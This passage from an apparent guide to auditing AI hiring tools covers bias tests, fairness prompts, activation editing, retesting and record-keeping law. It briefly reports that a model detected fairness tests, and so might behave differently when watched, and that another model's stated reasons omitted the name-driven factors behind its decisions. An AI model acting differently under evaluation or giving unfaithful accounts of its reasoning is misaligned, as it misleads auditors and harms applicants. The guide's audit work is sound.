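results conflict. Lukk points out that audits have produced contradictory results even for the same models, and the tests above include two examples.

GPT-3.5 rated women and racial minorities higher in the teacher audit, but it favoured White and male names in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. The two audits may have used different releases of the model, and they gave the model different tasks. In the teacher audit, it read a whole application with an interview and gave several scores. In the other, it read a short profile for an entry-level job and answered yes or no. Changing the school district made no difference to the teacher results, so the district's diversity is unlikely to explain the difference. Nobody has tested the other differences between the audits one at a time, so any of them could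 be responsible.

GPT-4o-mini, the other example, advanced women more often than men in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* but gave the male version of a résumé a higher salary in Keita and colleagues' test. This is partly because the tests signalled sex differently. In the salary test, the model responded to the male-coded phrases, while the name, title and pronouns had no detectable effect. So the two results may not conflict. The model could slightly favour women's names when choosing whom to call and also suggest higher salaries for applicants described as technical leads.

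Results in other tests also depend on how the test signals a candidate's gender or race. When Rozado deleted the gender label and left the names, women's share of the desirable outcomes fell from 56.4% to 54.1%. The models had also chosen White candidates very slightly less often than others, and that difference disappeared when he deleted the ethnicity label. Few real résumés state the applicant's race, so tests with labels may overstate how much a hiring tool would discriminate. Tests can also miss bias by checking too few characteristics. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025), which tested twelve models on 40 job descriptions, found less bias by gender and race in newer models but continuing bias by educational background.

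The task given to an AI system can change how it scores different groups, even when the résumés and names stay the same. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared scoring full résumés with scoring summaries of them. With full résumés, white men tended to score lowest and Black and Hispanic women higher, although the differences were small. With summaries, there was no such consistent pattern. A vendor that adds a summarising step to save money could therefore change the pattern of bias without changing the hiring criteria.

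Results also differ because the tests gave the model different amounts of context. Most gave it little information about the employer, and Keita and colleagues named no employer or vacancy. Karvonen and Marks found that including details of a real company could reveal gaps that did not appear with simple prompts.

An employer therefore cannot assume that its own tool will show the same bias that published tests found in the model. The published gaps can still help in deciding how large an audit should be. Most of the callback gaps in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* were under two percentage points, and an audit with a few hundred pairs would probably miss a gap that small.

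### What an instruction causes and what remains

An instruction can bring demographics into a model's answers. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) reports that adding an instruction about equity to medical test questions made models more likely to mention a patient characteristic that was not in the question, such as race or income. The share of answers that did so rose from 0.7% to 33.1%, with an increase in all 47 models.

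In the experiment's two controls, a nonsense instruction left the rate at 0.7%, and a neutral instruction of the same length had a far smaller effect than the equity instruction. The extra text alone therefore does not explain the change. Rates ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the equity instruction was worded. The headline figure measures how often models brought up demographics, not how often patients got worse advice. Most of these mentions were harmless, and only a small share altered the answer.

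The salary test by Keita and colleagues contains both an effect of the instruction and a gap that remains. These are the amounts by which the average estimate for the male version exceeded that for the female version when the model played an ordinary recruiter:

| Model | "Based on the name only" | "Based on the entire profile" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | $2,297 | $1,130 |
| DeepSeek | $3,486 | $1,924 |
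| Mistral | $4,846 | $2,088 |
| Llama | $1,009 | $2,082 |

For Mistral, switching to the more sensible instruction removed about $2,800 of the gap and left $2,088. For Llama, the same change widened the gap by about $1,100. Under the entire-profile instruction, all five models gave the male version a higher average estimate in both recruiter roles, by between 1% and 2.8%.

An instruction can also change results substantially for everyone while barely changing the gap between groups. When DeepSeek was told to act as a senior HR expert instead of an ordinary recruiter, its average salary estimate rose by $3,970, while the gap between the male and female versions went from $1,924 to $1,763.

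Some of the remaining gap came from the wording of the applications, so hiding names would not eliminate the gap. When Keita and colleagues separated names from descriptions, male-coded phrases such as "technical lead" raised the estimate by 1% to 2.9% in all four models they tested, under both roles.

Saying that a gap "remains" also means only that it persisted under the instructions tested. The teacher audit reworded the request but kept the same criteria, and Keita and colleagues changed which part of the profile the model should focus on. Changing a prompt's content can have a larger effect, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi found with the wording of job advertisements. If an auditor rewords the backend engineering prompt five times and the gap stays at 4 points, the culture-fit line could still be the cause, because all five versions contain it.

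## Whether telling a model to be fair works, and other corrections

When an audit finds a gap between groups, the easiest correction is to add a sentence telling the model not to discriminate. Early experiments suggested that this was often enough. Later experiments, with prompts closer to the ones real employers use, showed large gaps even when the prompt included such a sentence.

### The early results

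Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, had Anthropic's Claude 2.0 answer yes or no to 70 questions about people, such as whether to offer a job or approve a loan. Varying the person's age, sex and race gave 9,450 prompts. For each group, the researchers estimated a discrimination score, which is in effect:

score = ln(odds of a yes for the group) − ln(odds of a yes for a 60-year-old White man)

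A score of zero means no difference. If the White man has a 50% chance of a yes, a score of 1 means the other group has a 73% chance. Without a fairness instruction, the model favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and disfavoured people over 60.

The researchers then added different sentences to the prompts. Two of the most effective were a statement that discrimination is illegal and an instruction to decide as if all protected characteristics had been removed from the profile. Each reduced the average score to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into 54%. The new decisions correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the model had not started giving everyone the same answer. The researchers could not check whether the decisions were good, because the invented questions had no right answers.

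In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) took 1,000 real US loan applications, added a race and a credit score to each, and asked GPT-4 Turbo for a decision and an interest rate. The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical White applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Putting "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question eliminated the approval gap but only reduced the interest-rate gap to 0.14 points, so a lender that checked only approvals would have missed the remaining disparity. A sentence about complying with fair-lending law removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest-rate gap.

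Bowen and colleagues tested these sentences only on applications that stated the applicant's race. They did not test them in a separate experiment that signalled race through names, where the approval gap was smaller, at 1.3 points.

### Adding a real employer's text

Karvonen and Marks put one of four anti-bias instructions in every prompt they tested, including a long warning taken from Tamkin and colleagues. They then added job locations and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page to prompts that had shown almost no gap in interview rates. The table gives the gaps after this change, in percentage points, all of which favour Black candidates over White ones.

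| Anti-bias instruction | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o | Mistral Small 24B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short legal reminder | 11.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Long warning against favouring any group | 7.1 | 10.8 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Check for hidden assumptions | 7.5 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| Detailed statement on equal treatment | 9.6 | 11.3 | 8.3 | 13.0 |

No instruction was best for every model. The short reminder worked well with GPT-4o and poorly with Claude, while the long warning worked well with Mistral and poorly with Gemini. Each figure comes from at most 120 résumés, so chance explains some of the variation. Women also tended to have higher interview rates than men, usually by a smaller margin. When the researchers deleted the diversity language from Meta's description, the gaps in the commercial models stayed about the same size.

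These results show that a vendor cannot test a fairness instruction on a bare résumé and assume it will work once a customer adds its own text. The instructions may still have narrowed the gaps, but every run included one, so there is no baseline for comparison.

Another common suggestion is to ask the model for its reasons. With Meta's description in the prompt, asking for brief reasoning before the answer mostly removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when Karvonen and Marks added the instruction to accept only the top 10%. Reading the reasons did not help to find the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the name and pronouns changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or sex. In one case it accepted Tamika Williams because her military IT skills were transferable, but rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, partly for lacking experience at a modern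 technology company.

Two other studies found no reliable benefit from asking for reasons. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, asking for them slightly raised the average disparity across 18 models, from 0.065 to 0.072 when models compared two résumés and from 0.063 to 0.072 when they scored them. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that neither a request for reasons nor a statement encouraging diversity consistently reduced gender bias. Asking for reasons also made models up to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

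### A test in Japanese

Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, 2026) converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and paired each with twelve male and twelve female names. Five models scored them from 1 to 10 in Japanese. Résumés with women's names scored 0.16 points higher on average. The researchers then told the models to disregard name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name.

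The average advantage for women fell only to 0.14 points and was statistically significant in all five models. The instruction reduced the advantage by an estimated 0.023 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. It may therefore have removed as much as two-fifths of the advantage, or none of it. The study tested only one wording.

Removing the names reduced the estimated gap by 0.135 points, almost to zero. This was bound to happen, because the male and female versions of each application differed only in the name. The result confirms that the models were responding to names, but it is weak evidence that removing names would work as well on real applications, which contain other clues to gender.

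### Newer and partly contrary results

In *RupeeBias*, Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026) found that a fairness instruction usually helped. They asked nine recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, what starting salary an Indian computer science graduate should expect. They kept the degree and marks the same and varied the stated caste, religion, region, gender, disability or type of home town. Adding "Please ensure your response is fair and unbiased" to the system prompt reduced the average difference between matched answers for seven of the nine models in English and eight in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The largest reduction in English was from 46.8% to 34.9%, for the Indian model Sarvam 105B. For GLM 5.1, the difference grew in both languages. The measure ignores which group got the higher figure, so it counts random variation as a gap, and some of the improvement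 may come from steadier answers rather than fairer ones.

A mortgage audit from November 2026, *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues), had more mixed results. It tested four small open models on 8,373 real applications. Each model received the same finances twice, once with figures for a neighbourhood with a large minority population and once with figures for a mostly White one. Llama 3.1 8B denied the first version 12.0 percentage points more often on average. Telling it to ignore neighbourhood demographics cut the gap to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. For Qwen2.5-7B, a general instruction to decide fairly and obey lending law raised the gap from 4.1 points to 6.8. No wording reduced the gap in all four models.

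The instructions also changed the reasons for denial. With no fairness instruction, Qwen gave "Other" as a reason in 61.1% of denials for Black neighbourhoods in Illinois and 46.2% for the matched White ones. The general instruction raised the first figure to 68.1% and lowered the second to 41.7%. An applicant can respond to a reason such as too much debt, but not to "Other". The size of these effects is uncertain because the researchers did not use the chat format the models were trained on, which may have changed how strongly the system prompt influenced the models.

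The results may conflict because an instruction works better when the prompt states the characteristic outright. The prompts did so in the 2024 mortgage experiments and the Indian salary test, and the instruction mostly helped. In the Japanese test, the model had to ignore something it inferred from a name. The studies differ in too many other ways to establish this explanation, and the results for Llama and Qwen show that even a visible figure can be hard to neutralise. An employer can keep a fairness sentence if an ablation shows that the sentence helps in the employer's own tool, but should not count it as a correction until then.

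### Other corrections compared

| Correction | Who can carry it out | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a criterion | Whoever controls that text | None if the criterion was irrelevant to the job; otherwise the tool loses useful information |
| Replace a vague criterion with job-related ones | The employer, with the hiring manager | Possibly a gain, but new wording can make the model worse at recognising strong applicants |
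| Mask names and other signals | The vendor, or the employer before uploading | Little for names, more for languages or activities that matter in the job |
| Edit activations | Whoever runs the model and can change its internal calculations | Small on general tests, but acceptance rates can shift a lot |
| Change the model | The vendor, or the employer if the product offers a choice | Could go either way |
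| Take the decision away from the model | The employer | Depends on the people or rules that replace it |

**Deleting or rewriting a criterion** is the natural first choice when an ablation has traced the gap to a particular line. The same reasoning applies to inputs, such as the "minority population percentage" in the mortgage audit. A lender can leave that figure out instead of telling the model to ignore it. The neighbourhood's relative income might still act as a proxy, so the lender would have to test that separately.

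For the backend engineering post, the employer could replace "culture fit" with something a reader can check against the résumé, such as experience reviewing other people's code. The studies of fairness instructions did not change the hiring criteria, so they don't show how much this would help. Rewording can also do harm. In the test by Castleman and colleagues, the new prompt made Gemma 3 12B fairer to equally qualified applicants but worse at recognising stronger ones. The employer should keep the results for every version it tries, since a claimant may later argue that a less discriminatory alternative was available. Telling the model to favour the group that fared worse is legally risky.

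Masking software can remove names cheaply and reliably. In the Japanese study, OpenAI's Privacy Filter found every name and replaced it with a placeholder marking a private person. But GPT-4o then refused to evaluate 42% of the applications, so a vendor needs to check how its model handles the placeholder.

Models can also infer gender and ethnicity from details other than names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, models used the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies in anonymised résumés to identify gender with scores of 0.91 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and ethnicity with scores of 0.93 to nearly 1. Résumés with markers of Chinese and Caucasian men tended to do best. In a closer test, Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from languages alone, but relied mostly on activities and hobbies to identify gender. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, such as baking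 for women and building computers for men, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less. Employers can usually remove hobbies without losing anything relevant, but languages may be a qualification for the job.

**Editing activations.** Activations are the lists of numbers a model calculates at each of its layers as it processes text. Karvonen and Marks changed them so that race and sex had less influence on the decision:

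1. They ran the model on short descriptions of people from the data published by Tamkin and colleagues and averaged the activations for each group, such as people with White-associated and Black-associated names.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, which gives the direction in which the groups differ. They divided each number by its usual spread and scaled the result to a length of 1. Call this direction u.
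3. They measured where each group's average falls along u and took the midpoint, b.
4. As the model processed a real application, they moved every activation v to that midpoint:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose the White average is 4 along u and the Black average is 2, so the midpoint is 3. An activation at 3.8 moves back by 0.8 and one at 2.1 moves forward by 0.9, so both end up at 3. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers did this for race and sex at every layer and for every piece of text. They used the midpoint because setting the value to zero left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

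On four open models, the edit reduced the average gaps to below 2.5 percentage points, and usually to below 1. It also worked when the only racial signal was a college affiliation, which masking names would not have hidden. Some individual gaps were larger. For example, Gemma 3 12B still favoured women by 5.4 points under one of the four instructions.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. A more serious problem for an employer is that Gemma 3 12B's average acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0% with Meta's description in the prompt. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias. But under the short legal reminder, the rate rose from 43% to 72% for White candidates and from 56% to 73% for Black candidates, so the edit also made the model more lenient towards both groups. A vendor running an open model could make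 this edit, but an employer using a commercial model through its maker's interface could not.

Switching to a different model may remove a gap between groups, because these gaps vary widely from model to model, but neither brand nor size reliably predicts which model will be fairer. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, models from the same family had very different disparities, and larger models were not consistently fairer. The new model may also have a gap in the opposite direction, as several newer models did in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*.

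**Taking the decision away from the model.** The model can extract facts, such as years of Python experience, and leave the decision to a person or a fixed rule. Short, checkable fields are safer than a free-text summary, which can treat groups differently, as Rickman found with care records. Human recruiters discriminate too, and they may follow whatever the software suggests, so the model may in effect still be deciding if they see its score. Tamkin and colleagues warn that a person in an advisory role is not a sufficient safeguard on its own.

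### Retesting after a correction

To retest, the auditor first runs the original matched pairs through the old and new prompts in one session, which shows whether the change reduced the gap for those applications. This result will tend to overstate the improvement, because the auditor used the same pairs to choose the change. Trying several rewrites and keeping the best one makes the overstatement worse.

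The next test therefore needs new résumés and names that played no part in choosing the correction. They should reach the tool in the same way as ordinary applications, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked Claude Sonnet 5 to classify what it had been given, it identified a fairness test every time if the applications were openly comparable, 48% of the time if the researchers had disguised them, and 10% of the time if it saw only one.

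The auditor also has to decide how many fresh pairs to use. Suppose the employer wants to show that the remaining gap is under 3 percentage points in either direction, and 14% of pairs split, as in the earlier worked example. With 1,000 pairs, the margin of error is 2.3 points, so the measured gap would have to be below 0.7 points. A tool with no gap would pass only about 44% of the time. With 2,000 pairs, it would pass about 90% of the time.

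A correction for one group can harm another. Suppose the employer replaces "culture fit" with "confident in technical debates" and gets these invented results:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage for White over Black names | 4.0 points | 0.4 points |
| Advantage for men's over women's names | 0.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Unequal pairs in which the better applicant scored higher | 85% | 84% |

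An auditor who retested only race would approve the new prompt. The retest should cover every group in the original audit. It should measure selection rates as well as the gaps between groups, because a gap can close if the tool rejects more of the favoured group. The auditor should also run past applications through the new prompt, since matched pairs won't reveal a new criterion that one group meets less often.

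Some later changes should trigger another audit:

- a new model or model version
- an edit to the vendor's template, the job description or the employer's criteria
- new retrieved text, such as a rewritten careers page
- a different temperature, cut-off score or answer format
- an added step, such as summarising résumés before scoring them
- a complaint, or an unexplained change in a group's selection rate

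The employer may not hear about every change to the system. Running the same few hundred pairs of applications every week would help catch unreported changes. That is too few pairs to measure a small gap, but if their scores suddenly move, something in the system has changed and the employer should run the full test.

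## What the audit record should contain

An employer that rewrites its prompt in November may have to explain two years later why it rejected an applicant in October. By then the vendor may have replaced its template, and the model maker may have withdrawn the model. The employer will need an operating log of what happened to each real applicant and an audit file recording what the auditor tested and what the employer did about the result.

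The audit file and the log have to refer to each other, because only the audit file can show that an instruction disadvantaged a group, and only the log can show which applicants it applied to.

### The operating log

*Pramana* (2026), a proposal for recording the claims that AI agents make, points out that anyone auditing a black-box hiring tool has to reconstruct each candidate's scoring from logs afterwards. It is much easier if the tool writes a complete entry at the moment of decision. This invented entry concerns one applicant for the backend engineering post, under the six-line recruiting prompt discussed earlier:

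| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | D-88213, backend engineer |
| Applicant | A-0417 (name and group data in separate files) |
| Time of request | 2026-11-03, 14:22:09 UTC |
| Model and settings | Version dated 2026-08-14; temperature 0.2; reasoning off |
| Instructions | Vendor template 5.3; employer criteria 7; job description 4; no retrieved documents or stored preferences |
| Recruiter's request | "Score this applicant for the backend role" |
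| Hash of criteria 7 | 9f2c…e41b |
| Hash of the full request | 03d7…aa96 |
| Résumé | File A-0417-cv1 |
| Output | "Overall 58. Culture fit 4. Limited evidence of collaborative working." |
| Rule applied to the output | Advance at 60 or above |
| Human action | Recruiter R-12 opened the file at 15:03:10 and confirmed the rejection at 15:03:52 |
| Audit file | PA-2026-03 |

Many systems would record only "rejected". The fuller entry shows that the applicant missed the cut-off by two points, so a slightly higher culture-fit score might have changed the result. It also shows that the human review lasted 42 seconds.

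Somebody can edit a text without changing its version number, so the log also records a hash, which is a short code calculated from the text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters (shortened in the table). An auditor can hash the stored copy of criteria 7 and check that the result matches the hash in the log.

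Nobody can recover the text from a hash, so the employer has to keep the text as well. The full request needs its own hash, which will differ for every applicant because the request contains the résumé. A separate hash of the criteria lets an auditor find every decision made under the same wording.

Timestamps show the order of changes and decisions. The software should generate them in a single time zone for each decision and each time a new prompt version goes live. Anyone with full control of the log could still replace a text, its hash and its date together. Sending each day's hashes to the auditor or an outside timestamping service makes such a change much harder to hide.

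### The audit file

The matching audit file uses the invented figures from the earlier worked example:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Effect of "Score culture fit from 1 to 10" on Black-named and White-named applicants for the backend post. Sex, age and disability not tested |
| Versions tested | Template 5.3 and job description 4, with criteria 7 and with criteria 7 minus the culture-fit line; same model and settings as production |
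| Analysis plan | Fixed on 12 October 2026, before the run |
| Test cases | 2,000 matched pairs built from past applications; file and hash attached |
| Code | Script version 1.4; random seed 4417 |
| Raw outputs | 4,000 responses, no refusals; file and hash attached |
| Calculation | Gap of 4.0 points with the line and 0.4 without; effect 3.6 points, 95% interval 0.4 to 6.8 |
| Finding, 30 October | The deployed prompt disadvantages Black-named applicants. The line probably contributes, but the size of its effect is uncertain |
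| Response | Criteria 8, live on 10 November, replace the line with "experience reviewing other people's code"; retest on new pairs due 24 November |
| Approved by | Head of recruitment, 9 November |
| Decisions affected | All log entries under criteria 7 |

Together, the two records show that the employer rejected applicant A-0417 four days after the auditor reported the gap and a week before the new criteria went live. The employer can search the log for criteria 7, find everyone in the same position, and have a person look again at those who fell just short.

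The scope row should list what the auditor did not test, so that nobody later cites a test for race discrimination as evidence about disability discrimination. The record should also include abandoned rewrites and failed runs. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether criteria 8 was the first attempt or the best of twenty.

The code and raw outputs let someone else check the arithmetic. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) sets a good standard. Its released scripts regenerate every number in the paper from public data, with one command for each stage and a fixed random seed, which makes a program repeat the same random choices. An employer can make its choice of test cases and its calculations reproducible in the same way. But a commercial model may not repeat its answers, so the employer has to keep the original responses.

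### How records fail

Silent model updates are hard to spot in a log that records only the model's general name, because the entries from before and after an update look the same. Each entry should also record the dated version that the model maker's system returned with the answer. If the system doesn't return one, the weekly run of fixed test pairs described earlier can give an approximate date for the update.

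When a model maker retires a closed model, nobody outside the company can run it again. The employer can still recalculate results from stored outputs, but it cannot run new tests, such as removing the prompt's line on employment gaps. Running the old prompt on the replacement model tests a different system. The employer should therefore run ablations on the main suspect lines while the model is still available. An employer using an open model can also keep a copy of it.

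The employer's log often lacks the vendor's text because it records only what the employer sent to the vendor, whose software then adds its template before calling the model. Recording a version number such as "template 5.3" is of little use unless someone kept the text of that version. The contract should require the vendor to supply the assembled request or to store it for as long as the employer needs it.

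Overwriting usually happens by accident. A manager edits the criteria on a settings page and saves the change, and the old wording is gone. Published audits get overwritten too. For *Auditing the Audits*, presented in June 2025, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected bias audits that New York City requires employers to publish. They noticed a pattern of employers or auditors posting each new audit at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier version. They had to drop one report because it disappeared before they could verify their data. A system that saves each new version without replacing the old ones avoids this.

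Missing group data can make a complete log useless for calculating selection rates. Of the 116 audits in the study, 83% lacked race or sex information for some applicants, and several lacked it for far more applicants than they had it for. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. Suppose a group has *n* known applicants, the tool selected *s* of them, and *x* applicants did not state their group. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between:

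s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

Suppose the tool advances 90 of 200 applicants known to be Black, or 45%, and the most-selected group has a rate of 50%. The reported impact ratio is 0.90. If another 100 applicants did not state their race, the Black selection rate could be anywhere from 30% (90 of 300) to 63% (190 of 300), and the impact ratio anywhere from 0.60 to 1.27.

Among the published ratios for which the researchers could calculate bounds, 70% could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing demographic data came from one group. The researchers recognise that this is unlikely. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Because that still leaves a lot of uncertainty, an audit file should report the number of applicants with unknown demographics beside every ratio.

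### Why a model's stated reasons are weak evidence

The log entry for A-0417 includes a reason, "Limited evidence of collaborative working", which may not explain the score. A language model writes its reasons in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process checks them against the calculation that produced the score. In this entry the model also wrote the reason after the score, so the written reason cannot have influenced the number. If a model writes its reasoning first, that reasoning can affect the answer, but so can other things in the prompt that the model never mentions.

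Two experiments described earlier support this. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring test, Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning never mentioned race or sex, even where changing only the name and pronouns had reversed its decision. In the November 2026 mortgage audit by Agarwal and colleagues, the reasons Qwen gave varied with the neighbourhood's racial make-up even though the finances were the same, so a compliance officer could not rely on those reasons to summarise the applicant's finances.

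A model's stated reason for a score is better treated as a hypothesis. If the log says a résumé scored 58 because it lacked evidence of teamwork, the auditor can add clear evidence of teamwork and run the résumé repeatedly. If the score stays near 58, the lack of evidence probably did not cause the low score. If the score rises, evidence of teamwork does affect it, but the auditor still has to swap the name on the résumé to find out whether the model scores the same evidence differently for different people.

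The log should still keep the reasons. The recruiter read them before confirming the rejection, so they may have influenced the human decision even if they had nothing to do with the model's score.

### Retention and privacy

The considerations so far favour keeping more data for longer, but the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart require organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. People can ask an organisation to erase their data, but it may refuse if it needs the data for legal claims or to meet a legal obligation. In the EU, that obligation must come from EU or member-state law, so a multinational could not cite California's retention rule as its legal obligation to keep résumés from applicants in Paris.

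The full assembled request is the best evidence of what the model received, but it contains the applicant's whole résumé. Storing its parts separately reduces the conflict between keeping evidence and protecting applicants' privacy. Templates, criteria, settings and hashes usually reveal nothing about applicants, so an employer can keep them for many years. Résumés, outputs and recruiters' requests need a fixed deletion date, but a complaint should suspend deletion. Replacing names with codes limits who can identify an applicant, but coded data is still personal data under the GDPR as long as somebody holds the key.

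After the employer deletes the résumé, it can still show which instructions applied to A-0417, but it cannot rerun the decision. Before deleting résumés, it should calculate selection rates by group and save the counts.

Data on race, religion and health is the hardest part of the record, because a discrimination audit needs it and the GDPR gives it special protection. The EU's AI Act originally let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, under conditions that included deleting it once they had corrected the bias. Amendments of July 2026 extended the legal basis for certain bias-detection processing, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). An employer should still store this data separately from the log and keep it away from recruiters.

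### California's four-year rule

California has the most demanding retention rule of those covered here. Regulations in force since 1 October 2025 require employers to keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years (California Civil Rights Council, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025). The previous period was two years. The four years run from the date of the record or the personnel action, whichever is later (California Employers Association, *AI and Employee Data*, 2026). If an employer writes criteria in January 2026 and is still using them to reject people in November 2027, it should keep them until November 2031.

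The regulation is not explicit about whether this covers a custom prompt. Data Protection Report's *California’s anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025) quotes the relevant passages, which offer three possible grounds for covering one.

The list of records to keep includes "selection criteria". "Prefer recent graduates" is a selection criterion in the ordinary sense, whether a manager writes it in a memo or in a prompt. This is the simplest argument for keeping the prompt lines that the employer wrote, and it does not depend on any definition of AI.

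The list also includes "automated-decision system data", which covers data "used in or resulting from the application of" the system. The model receives the prompt every time it scores an applicant, so the prompt is technically an input. An employer could argue that "data" means information about people. The examples that the California Employers Association quotes, such as data provided by or about applicants, somewhat support that reading.

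The third route is the second half of the same definition, which covers data used "to develop or customize" the system for "a particular employer". A job description and six lines of criteria turn a general screening tool into this employer's tool for hiring backend engineers. The employer could again argue that an instruction is part of the system and not data used to customise it. That distinction seems strained for a language model, which takes in instructions and information as the same kind of text.

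The drafting history is unclear. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025) explain in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, an article for the employers' law firm Littler, that the Council narrowed an earlier draft. Their summary lists "all data inputs" and all outputs among the records employers no longer have to keep, but they later read the final definition as covering inputs and outputs. The clearest cut was to the data used to train the underlying model, which has little bearing on prompts.

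On balance, an employer should assume that the rule covers its own criteria, job description and settings. Whether the rule covers the vendor's shared template is less certain. The template is an input to every decision, but it does not customise the tool for one employer, and the general retention duty concerns records the employer "created or received". An employer that never received the template may have nothing to keep. Waddell and colleagues note that the Council also dropped a clause that would have required anyone who sells or provides such a system to keep records. Some vendors may still have their own duties, because the rules treat a company as the employer's agent if it performs a function the employer traditionally performed. Nobody should rely on those duties to preserve the template, but the contract can specify who must keep it.

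Employers should keep the audit file for at least the same four years, because the regulations make the quality, recency and results of anti-bias testing, and the employer's response to those results, relevant to a discrimination claim.

### Logs and documentation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act classes systems that screen or evaluate job applicants as high-risk. Its record-keeping rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, published on 24 July 2026 and in force three days later, extended the deadlines, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The rules will now apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

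From that date, a provider must build a high-risk system so that it automatically records events while it operates. Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum is short compared with California's four years. Because the duty covers only logs under their control, an employer whose vendor hosts everything may have no logs to keep.

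The Act sets out minimum log contents for certain biometric identification systems but not for hiring tools. Hiring tools must log events relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system after sale and checking how it operates. An auditor could reasonably argue that nobody can do these things for a language model without knowing the prompt version, though a vendor could argue that dates, scores and error messages are enough.

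Technical documentation is the provider's job. The provider must draw it up before putting the system on the market, keep it up to date, and hold it for ten years afterwards. It has to cover:

- the system's version and its relation to earlier ones
- any pre-trained models from other companies, and how the provider integrated or modified them
- the main design choices and the assumptions behind them
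- the tests, including measures of potentially discriminatory impacts, with dated and signed reports

A vendor's template would fit under the second or third heading, although the list does not mention system prompts. The employer's own criteria are less likely to appear, because managers write them after the vendor has sold the tool. An employer that wants a record of its own instructions will therefore have to keep one itself. The documentation is for regulators, who can demand it, and the Act gives rejected applicants no general right to read it.

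### What a published audit leaves out

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the best-known example of a compulsory public audit. Employers covered by the law may use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

Under this law, the audit of a tool that selects people must give each group's selection rate and impact ratio, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For a tool that scores people, the audit replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median of the whole sample. The summary must also give the number of people whose group is unknown. Auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. No audit result makes a tool illegal under this law.

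The median rule can hide a disparity at the cut-off the employer actually uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the ratio at that cut-off is 5% ÷ 15%, or 0.33.

*Null Compliance* (2024) calls these exercises "disparate impact" audits because they measure one type of bias and cover only race and gender. The required figures omit age and disability, so they would not reveal an instruction to prefer recent graduates. They would also not reveal an instruction to deduct points from women if the model did not follow it.

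Gerchick and colleagues gathered every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. Just over half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. They could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. In 86%, they could not identify the date the employer first used the tool, although the law requires that date. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a change in the results from 2023 to 2024 reflected a different tool or different applicants.

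Readers often could not tell whose applicants an audit described. The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers and jobs, so an employer can publish an audit containing little or none of its own data. The researchers found apparently identical results for HireVue tools in reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. Auditors may use test data where real data is scarce, and 16% of the reports did. At least one audit generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which cannot show how the tool treats anyone.

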